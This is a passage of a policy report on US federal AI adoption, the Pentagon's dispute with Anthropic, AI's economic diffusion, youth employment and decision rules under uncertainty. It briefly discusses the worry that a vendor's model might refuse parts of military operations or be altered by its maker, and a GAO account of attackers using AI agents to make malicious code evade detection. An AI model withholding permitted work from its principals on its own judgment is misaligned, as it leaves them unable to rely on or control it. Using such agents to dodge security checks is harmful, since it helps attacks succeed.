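Only half of the listed uses, 1,818, had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventories also count every entry equally, whether it serves three analysts or a whole department, and they can omit the most common tools. Unless a use is high-impact, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use ordinary commercial AI products without listing each use, so a chatbot available to 100,000 employees might not add to the total.

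An earlier GAO audit, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), found that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Generative AI's share of all AI uses at those agencies grew from about 6% to 25%.

The Pentagon's inventory is much smaller, with 378 uses in February 2026, but the department has also published figures on how many people use AI. MeriTalk (2026) reported that GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months of its launch. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day". Harper (2026) adds in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump returned to office.

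Other reports blur these categories. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) called all 1.5 million users in June "daily" users, three times Mazol's later estimate. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a claim by the Pentagon's top AI officer that conflicts with a total of 1.7 million unless the two officials counted different things, such as accounts and people. Mazol's figures are more useful because they separate people who have tried the platform from those who rely on it.

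| Measure | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Have access | 3 million | 100% |
| Have used it | 1.7 million | 57% |
| Use it almost every day | 500,000 | 17% |
| Do their work measurably better | Unknown | Unknown |

For an office tool less than a year old, 17% is fast, but it is partly the result of orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's letter introducing the platform told every member of the department to log in, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff could not bring a product into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, which is reasonable, but such a rule raises usage whether or not it improves the product.

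### From use to better work

A second official quoted in the same article was far less satisfied. At home, with a paid subscription to Claude, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the setup of GenAI.mil, which could not connect to other software, read the official's inbox, or let the official build agents.

That is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different systems. The complaint about agents also seems to conflict with the Pentagon's statement in April that staff had already built 100,000 of them, though the official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent". A chatbot with saved instructions is easy to build on a closed platform, while a program that reads messages and acts in other systems needs permissions that GenAI.mil did not provide. Even so, the official's experience is what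 the diffusion view would predict, since the Pentagon had some of the world's best models but had not connected them to its staff's work.

If each of the 500,000 daily users saves half an hour a day, together they save 250,000 hours, equal to the working day of about 31,000 people, or 1% of the department's staff. If all staff saved that much, the saving would be about 6%. But saved time is a gain only if people do something useful with it, and some of it goes into checking the model's answers.

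The same question applies to civilian uses. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaires and other records from inspections of health facilities. Faster reading would help patients if inspectors then visited more hospitals or found more problems, but it would harm them if inspectors missed a problem because the summary left it out. Counting users or documents would not show which has happened.

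As of August 2026, the Wilson Center's audit of the Action Plan had likewise found little evidence that purchasing had improved. Agencies could get better evidence at modest cost. The Pentagon's task force cannot visit every unit at once, so it could visit them in random order and compare units it has helped with similar ones still waiting. It would need to decide beforehand what to measure, such as days to complete a maintenance request and errors found later.

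A shortage of compute may also soon limit use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September, "We don't have the capacity", and asked for models no larger than each task requires. A chip shortage can therefore limit adoption in a single department as well as in a whole country.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude in its classified systems when its dispute with the company began. Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence in Maven, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

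In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive three days to accept it, and the company refused two days later. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. The main dates come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

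Besides ending a contract, the designation stops other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explains. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if a model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), officials normally reserve the designation for companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries.

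Hegseth made the designations under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. Anthropic (2026) lists both cases in its appeal brief. In California, a federal judge suspended one designation in March and in late August found it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In Washington, the federal appeals court refused to suspend the other in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

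On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

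The Pentagon took about seven months to carry out the order to remove Claude, longer than planned. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, it missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, said that staff had moved about 90% of the classified work to other models. The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

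The Pentagon has a serious argument about control. Officials answer to elected leaders for how the armed forces fight, and they can't plan an operation around a tool that may refuse part of it. A model's maker can also change its behaviour with an update. The department could address much of that fear by testing a fixed version and running it on its own computers, where Anthropic could not alter it. Limits already trained into the model would remain, but testers could look for them before the department relied on it. The case for declining to buy Claude is therefore much stronger than the case for barring every contractor from using it on defence work.

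The ruling may also discourage other suppliers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade group CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what could count as a supply chain risk. Some companies will drop their own safety limits to sell to the government. Others may stay away, which would work against M-25-22's goal of increasing competition.

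For now the Pentagon can replace Claude without losing much capability, since OpenAI's best models score about the same. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster than both, though he had reason to present the change as a success. The Pentagon would lose more by dropping a lab that had pulled ahead, especially if progress were fast. People who expect an intelligence explosion should therefore worry most about the government quarreling with a leading lab shortly before that lab's models start to improve rapidly.

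### Dependence and mistakes

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier. That lesson holds whoever was right about the contract. If a supplier's model stopped improving and the department needed seven months to replace it, its staff would end up using a model weaker than the best by a factor of 1.5 with one doubling of capability a year, or 57 with ten doublings a year.

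Having three models on GenAI.mil reduces this risk, but only if staff can switch between them in practice. An office that has written hundreds of instructions for one model has to test them all again on another. Agencies could practise by moving a real task to a second supplier once a year and recording how long it takes.

Mistakes matter most where AI influences decisions about benefits, medical care, policing or the use of force. Even a tool with low error rates can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones when fraud is rare. Suppose an agency screens a million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, with a tool that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 2% of honest claims. It would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged claims would be honest. M-25-21's safeguards are meant for cases like this, but they apply only if the agency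 recognises a use as high-impact, and FedScoop found that agencies vary widely in how many such uses they disclose.

The armed forces have fewer outside checks, because much of their work is secret. In October 2026 the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed briefing on how the administration uses AI to inform military operations, including what records it keeps and what its contracts allow (Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). If an officer acts on a target list that a model helped to produce, investigators will need records of the model's version, its inputs and the officer's changes to find out who or what went wrong.

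AI can also weaken the checks that remain. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports that lawmakers rely on for oversight. This can save time on reports that nobody would have read closely, but if officials don't verify them, Congress may receive fluent accounts that nobody in the department can vouch for.

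GAO's October report found that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI lacked the staff for the work and a clear division of duties with other parts of the department, and it recommended fixing both problems. The department says it aims to speed up adoption by making its AI systems safe and trustworthy, which it calls responsible AI. A commander who has seen a system fail in testing and then seen the fault repaired has better grounds for using it than one who has only been ordered to use it.

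### What adoption is worth if AI improves very fast

On the diffusion view, these reforms are central. The models already on GenAI.mil could do far more than most staff ask of them, so each connected database or redesigned procedure is useful even if the models never improve. This view is also a reason to put more effort into the work that follows a purchase than into the purchase itself.

Parts of adoption depend on permission, however intelligent models become. Someone still has to give a model a security clearance, let it into a classified network and accept responsibility for its mistakes. An agency that starts on these only when an intelligence explosion begins will be too late. Someone who expects an explosion could object that most of the current work on adoption is wasted, because later models will do it unaided, and that may be true of tasks such as travel forms.

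Delays also set users back further when progress is fast. Users who wait 203 days for approval fall behind the public by a factor of about 1.5 with one doubling a year and 47 with ten doublings a year. Cutting the wait to the Pentagon's target of 30 days reduces those factors to 1.06 and 1.8. Speeding up security reviews therefore matters more on the explosion view than on the diffusion view, though people rarely include it among measures for preserving a lead.

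A broader reply to the objection is that a state unable to use or judge advanced AI cannot oversee it or defend itself against it. Evaluators have to run a new model on difficult tasks and recognise when its answers are wrong. An official with the power to block a release needs colleagues who can tell a real danger from a fault in the test. If the government has no such people, it has to rely on what the labs say about their models.

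Defence provides the clearest evidence. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker who used several AI agents in June to test malicious code against different security products and find versions that would escape detection. Defenders can use the same technology to search source code for weaknesses and sift network traffic, but an agency still waiting for approval to use it must face such attackers with older tools. In GAO's other example, from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Better login security, a cheaper remedy that requires no AI, would have helped there.

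The reply supports some kinds of adoption much more than others. Teaching 3 million people to use a chatbot does little to prepare the government for an intelligence explosion. A few thousand evaluators, cyber defenders and intelligence analysts matter far more, and they need the newest models, enough compute and access to classified networks within days. Mazol said the Pentagon intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. That would help these specialists more than another million accounts for unclassified office work.

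Even that kind of adoption can make oversight harder. An agency that depends on a lab's model for daily operations has a reason not to block or delay the next one. When AI companies and others called for slower development in September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He may be right, but he also runs the department's adoption programme. The officials who decide whether a model is safe should therefore work in a different agency from those who need it, and should not rely on a lab's own models to check its work.

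## Training workers and spreading AI through the economy

Private firms will decide most of what AI does to the economy. In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of American businesses used AI, up from 17.3% eleven months earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. National productivity and total employment have changed little so far. Governments hope to speed up adoption with training, subsidies and clearer rules, partly on the theory that the country that uses a technology most widely gains the most power from it.

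### Why adoption might decide national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding set out this theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, keep improving, have uses in almost every industry and become more useful as people invent things to go with them. Ding argues that they raise productivity substantially only after spreading through the economy over a long period.

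*Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review by Wellisz (2024) for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, presents Ding's book as a challenge to the older theory that a country rises by dominating a few new industries before anyone else and collecting the profits. Simple arithmetic supports Ding. Doubling the output of an industry that makes up 3% of the economy would grow the economy by 3%, while a technology that raised productivity by 10% in the rest of the economy would grow it by almost 10%.

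According to Ding, a technology spreads fastest where many people have ordinary engineering skills. A few scientists can invent a new kind of model, but every warehouse and insurance office needs someone to adapt it to the work done there. Ding therefore focuses mostly on the schools, universities and professional bodies that train large numbers of engineers to a common standard. A government that accepted this argument would give community colleges priority over visas for star researchers.

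Faster economic growth takes years to make a country more powerful. The economist Jason Furman expects AI to help raise American productivity growth from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. If a rival's productivity growth stayed at 1.5%, the American economy would grow 22% larger relative to the rival's over twenty years. That would pay for a much larger army, but it would come too late to decide a crisis in 2028.

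### Japan and the United States in the computer age

Ding's most recent historical case is the contest between Japan and the United States over computing. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors and led in consumer electronics. Many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. The US government responded by signing a trade agreement on chips in 1986 and funding Sematech, a research consortium, in 1987.

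In the mid-1990s, however, productivity growth rose in the United States, from about 1.5% a year to almost 3%. Part of the gain came from making computers, but much came from industries that used them, such as retail and wholesale trade. Japan had no comparable revival. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, gives Ding's explanation that the United States had a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists who could put computers to use across the workforce. American universities had been opening computer science departments since the 1960s.

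Japan's case fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Its property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, its banks spent years dealing with bad loans, and its population was ageing, so growth would probably have slowed regardless of what its engineers knew. American companies also developed the microprocessor and the dominant operating systems in this period, which makes it hard to separate the benefits of using computers from the benefits of inventing them. The late nineteenth century offers a cleaner comparison. Germany led in chemistry, but the United States used machine tools more widely and became the larger industrial power.

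### Objections to the theory

Ding relies on three industrial revolutions, and a historian who already knows which country won can usually find some skill that it had more of. His account also has a gap on politics, because a large economy gives a government resources, but its leaders still have to turn them into weapons, alliances and influence. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate about the book, and Daniel Drezner titled his contribution "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions".

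A follower may also be less able to rely on other countries' inventions than in the past. A firm that rents an American model over the internet can lose access overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026. Sellers of nineteenth-century factory machines could not switch them off after the sale. Open-weight models reduce this risk, but the chips to run them come from very few suppliers.

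The most important objection for AI is that the technology may supply the skills needed to spread it. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but an AI system that writes software can already do part of the work of connecting itself to a company's records, and a better one might do most of it. Broad engineering skill would then be less scarce, and Ding's main policy would lose much of its value. Past revolutions are still a reasonable guide to the parts of adoption that depend on permission, trust and bargaining inside a firm, but a poor guide to the technical parts, which AI is making easier.

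### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Other surveys report much higher adoption because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights each firm by its number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) includes a survey of individuals about whether they use generative AI at work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed firms with at least 20 employees for the French central bank.

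| What the survey counts | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses of all sizes | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American businesses with 250 or more employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| American businesses, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals who use generative AI at work, United States | November 2025 | 41% |
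| Firms whose executives answered, four countries | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| French firms with 20 or more employees | February–April 2026 | 67% |

The Census figure is the most useful for following change, but only while the question stays the same. In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that measured adoption jumped to about 18%. A chart running from 3.7% to 24.6% would exaggerate the growth. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with the president's order. An owner who uses a chatbot to write invoices may hesitate to call it "Super Intelligence", so later answers may not be comparable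 with earlier ones.

Firms' plans have predicted their use of AI fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched that. Half of American businesses will use AI by late 2029 if adoption keeps rising by about eight percentage points a year, or by mid-2028 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Either would be much faster than the spread of electricity, but the survey counts a firm as a user even if one employee tried a tool once.

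AI use is still limited. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among the French firms using AI, 31% had seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all the firms in the survey.

China, unlike the United States, has set targets for AI adoption. Its AI Plus plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, calls for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It covers industry, science, consumer products, public services and government. The targets are not comparable with the Census figures because the plan doesn't define penetration, and a phone with an AI assistant might count. Local officials who have to meet the targets also have a reason to count generously. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading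 them, and the plan may be an attempt to correct that. The shortage of chips could also slow adoption once many firms want to run agents all day.

### What has happened to productivity

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) puts average growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since then. The 2026 figure is closer to the earlier average, but Furman told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July that growth had averaged 2.1% since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that most of the recent improvement probably comes from causes that predate generative AI.

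Furman thinks AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from an "AI miracle". Mihov calculated that American firms in 2026 were producing less than before with the same workers and equipment.

A small average gain can hide large differences between firms. Furman divides firms into a majority that hardly use AI, perhaps a tenth that have learned to use it well, and others that have hired people to experiment with it but haven't yet benefited. Suppose all firms are the same size, a tenth of them become 8% more productive, another tenth become 3% less productive, and the rest don't change. Average productivity rises by 0.5%, about the amount Furman attributes to AI. If the experimenters then succeed and others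 copy them, growth picks up even if the models don't improve. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because productivity dips before it rises.

Building data centres has affected the economy more visibly than using AI has. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put the extra investment into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen by 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports. In the simulation, the construction boom therefore raised GDP by only 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These gains come from spending and would reverse if the spending stopped. Furman sees some signs of a separate gain in productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

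### What has happened to young workers

The strongest sign of an effect on jobs is among workers early in their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared changes in employment since November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of these workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, and growth in the rest accounts for almost as much of that gap as the losses do. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment held up.

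Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and absent where they use it to help with their own work. That pattern is hard to explain with interest rates or remote work alone. But the gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

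*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census working paper based on government records, offers similar evidence. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI during the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out. But the paper finds that hiring dropped immediately, even though fewer than 4% of businesses were using AI almost a year later. Either employers cut hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else was also reducing hiring in these industries.

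*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Fewer people also left their jobs, so total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for lower youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. A November report in Head Topics adds that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause there.

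The studies differ in what they are able to show.

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking managers | Yotzov and colleagues | Whether managers have noticed an effect in their own firm | Effects they overlook, or that fall on competitors |
| Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Which jobs and age groups are changing | Whether AI or something else about those jobs is the cause |
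| Comparing heavy users of AI with other firms | Bergeaud and colleagues | Whether users are growing or shrinking relative to others | Whether AI changed the firm, or a certain kind of firm chose AI |
| Simulating the economy | Furman | What an investment boom of a given size would do in the model | Whether the real economy works like the model |

Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) warns that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they wanted for other reasons, so employers' announcements are weaker evidence of AI's effect on jobs than payroll data.

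### What slows a firm down

In the French survey, 38% of firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to using more AI. Firms that do find a use run into other problems. An insurer that wants AI to help settle claims might face all of these:

| Obstacle | At the insurer | Policy that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Old claims are scanned pages in three incompatible systems | Common data standards, subsidies for digital records |
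| Redesign of work | Every claim still waits for the same two signatures | Advisers and demonstration projects |
| Liability | Nobody knows who pays if the model wrongly rejects a claim | Legal rules that assign responsibility |
| Regulation | The insurer can't tell whether its regulator will accept the system | Sandboxes, sector rules |
| Skills | Staff can't tell when the model is wrong | Training subsidies |

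Hardly anyone has tested these policies on AI, so the evidence comes mostly from older technologies.

From 2011 the US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records that met common standards. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones. Annual growth in adoption rose from about 3 to 14 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from almost nothing to about 3 among the others, so the programme probably added around eight points a year. Public money can therefore get organisations to install a system, but the programme cost more than $30 billion, and many hospitals still struggled to exchange records with one another for years afterwards.

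**Redesign of work.** Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free management consulting for randomly chosen textile plants in India, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Because the plants were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that outside advice can change how a firm works. But the consultants spent months on each plant, and no government could afford that for every small business. Cheaper help has a worse record. A discount on software, for example, doesn't attract firms that can't think of a use for it. Britain offered small firms a discount on business software in 2022, hoping to reach 100,000, but so few applied that it closed the scheme after about a year.

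**Regulation.** In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering Britain's sandbox. This shows that investors valued the regulator's attention, but not that banks or their customers adopted new technology any sooner, which would be the aim of an AI sandbox. Clear rules for a whole sector would reach many more firms than a sandbox that admits a few dozen at a time.

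Evidence is thinnest on liability for AI mistakes. A rule that makes an insurer pay for the mistakes of an AI model it uses would discourage it from using the model, while a rule that makes the developer pay would raise the model's price. Either rule would at least let another company insure the risk, which is difficult while nobody knows who will have to pay.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not. Some of that difference must come from the kind of employer that encourages AI, but it suggests that a manager's encouragement may increase use as much as a course would. Training subsidies often pay for courses that would have taken place anyway. When the Netherlands gave employers an extra tax deduction for training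 workers aged 40 or over, Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek found that employers mostly postponed training until their workers turned 40. The Action Plan's proposal to treat AI courses as a tax-free benefit could also end up subsidizing training that would have happened without it.

### What retraining has achieved

Retraining for people who have lost their jobs has a different purpose from training that helps a firm adopt AI. Evaluators judge this retraining by what participants later earn. The results are mixed and depend heavily on the programme's design.

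The US Department of Labor tested its main programme for jobseekers by randomly assigning people in 28 areas to different levels of help. Personal help from a caseworker raised earnings. Also offering them paid training made little or no measurable difference within 30 months, partly because many people who were not offered it found training elsewhere.

Studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, have found both lower and higher earnings among participants, depending on the method. A 2012 evaluation for the department compared participants with similar workers and found that participants earned less over the following four years because they had spent part of that time in class. Benjamin Hyman later studied applications that happened to go to more lenient officials. He found that workers who got in this way earned about $50,000 more over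 ten years than those who did not, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman's method is more convincing because the lenient officials' workers should otherwise resemble the rest, whereas people who choose a long course may differ from those who take the first job they find.

Training programmes built around a particular industry have done best. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of courses that screened applicants, taught skills that local employers had asked for and helped people find work afterwards. Earnings rose by more than 10% and, in the best programmes, by over 30%. Governments have found it hard to expand such programmes because the programmes depend on careful selection and on employers with vacancies.

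The payroll data suggest that firms are hiring fewer beginners, and none of these programmes was designed for that problem. If so, programmes for dismissed workers will not reach the people affected, because they were never hired. Subsidised apprenticeships or first jobs would fit better. An employer that gives junior work to AI saves money now but leaves employers with fewer experienced workers to hire in ten years, which is a reason for the government to share the cost of training beginners.

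### Training and income support if AI improves very fast

On the explosion view, a course's value depends mainly on how long its lessons stay useful. Suppose a course in a particular AI tool costs $2,000 and makes a worker $1,500 a year more productive. It pays for itself after 16 months. If the tool lasts five years, the course returns $7,500. If after a year a better model replaces the tool or makes careful instructions unnecessary, the course loses $500. Short, cheap courses can still be worthwhile under those conditions, but a two-year qualification in today's software is unlikely to pay off.

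General skills should last longer. A nurse who understands why a dose is dangerous can check any model's advice, and someone who can break a problem into parts can direct future AI agents. But even these skills would lose much of their market value if AI surpassed people in every field. Someone who expects that within a few years can't recommend any training as protection against it, though training may help people through the transition.

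Income support doesn't require guessing which occupations will survive. But American unemployment insurance usually requires recent earnings, so it would miss graduates who haven't found a first job. Because changing the law takes time, Congress could decide in advance that payments will start or last longer when employment falls by a set amount, as some unemployment benefits already do when a state's jobless rate rises. On the diffusion view, such a rule would cost almost nothing until it was needed.

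The rule would need quick and detailed data. National surveys are too small to follow 22-year-olds in a single occupation, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP. They now publish regular indicators from these records, which cover only ADP's clients and overrepresent large firms. State governments already collect wage records from nearly every employer for unemployment insurance. If they also asked for each worker's occupation and published the totals within weeks, officials could see a sudden loss of jobs in time to respond, and could tell whether employers had dismissed workers or stopped hiring.

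Customers' payments help frontier labs buy chips, and the labs use many of those chips for research. A subsidy that gets a million firms using AI a year earlier therefore also speeds up frontier AI progress a little, which people who fear an intelligence explosion should take into account. The exception is a subsidy that pays for training, data and advice that firms can use with any model.

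## Which policies hold up under both beliefs

Governments have to decide on chip controls, AI training and other policies before anyone knows whether the explosion view or the diffusion view is right. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, and different rules can lead to different policies even when the facts are the same.

### Choosing without a forecast

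Suppose a government can focus on preserving the AI lead, speeding up adoption, or a mix of the two. The table gives each choice an invented score in each world, with 100 for the best result. The last column shows each choice's largest regret, which is the most its score falls below that of the best choice in the same world.

| Policy | If AI explodes | If AI spreads slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
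| Lead-preservation | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Adoption-acceleration | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Mix | 80 | 85 | 20 |

The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. An official multiplies a policy's score in each world by the probability of that world and adds the results. At even odds, lead-preservation scores 70, adoption-acceleration 60 and the mix 82.5. The mix has the highest expected value whenever the probability of an explosion is between 20% and 69%, so people can disagree widely about that probability and still choose the same policy. Even someone who puts it at 10% would lose only 7.5 points by choosing the mix over adoption-acceleration.

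Another rule ignores probabilities and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It also picks the mix, whose regret never exceeds 20.

The mix does well because it beats the average of the two pure policies, which would be 60 if AI explodes and 70 if it spreads slowly. That is plausible if the first measures in each group achieve the most. But half the effort can also bring much less than half the benefit. Smugglers can get around chip controls that nobody enforces, and training achieves little if staff have no tools to practise on. Suppose the mix yields only 50 if AI explodes and 70 if it spreads slowly. It then never has the highest expected value, whatever the chance of an explosion. Even at 43%, where the two pure policies tie at about 66, the mix scores 61. Yet a government that hedges only to limit its regret would still choose the mix, because its largest regret is 50, against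 60 and 80 for the pure policies.

How the regret rule ranks two policies can also depend on which other options are on the list. In the example with the better mix, adding a crash programme that yields 160 if AI explodes and nothing if it doesn't raises the mix's largest regret from 20 to 80. Lead-preservation then ranks best, with a largest regret of 60. This happens even though the rule would not select the crash programme itself, which has a largest regret of 100.

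Expected value avoids that problem but needs probabilities. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating them. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules of the game. For AI risk, there is no record of similar events or precise model to use, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to any calculation that needs an exact probability, but a weaker one when the official only has to decide whether the probability lies between 20% and 69%. Those limits are also uncertain, however, because they come from uncertain scores.

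*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a method for cases like this used at the research organisation RAND. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, whereas in an ordinary analysis they would predict the future and then look for the best plan. They run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the combinations in which the plan fails, change the plan and test it again.

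Analysts tried this on the long-range plan of a water agency in Southern California, which had not considered climate change. In about 120 of 200 cases, the plan failed, costing at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected. The agency could not predict any of these, but it could watch for them. The analysts kept the same early investments and added a check every five years, with corrective action if demand outgrew supply by a set amount. That alone cut the number of failures to about 30. Adding some recycling and water storage cut it to 25.

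The method can also show when a conclusion depends on one assumption. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that federal terrorism insurance would be costly for taxpayers. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND found that assuming almost any other level of compensation would have changed their answer. The argument for selling chips likewise depends on the assumption that AI progress has levelled off.

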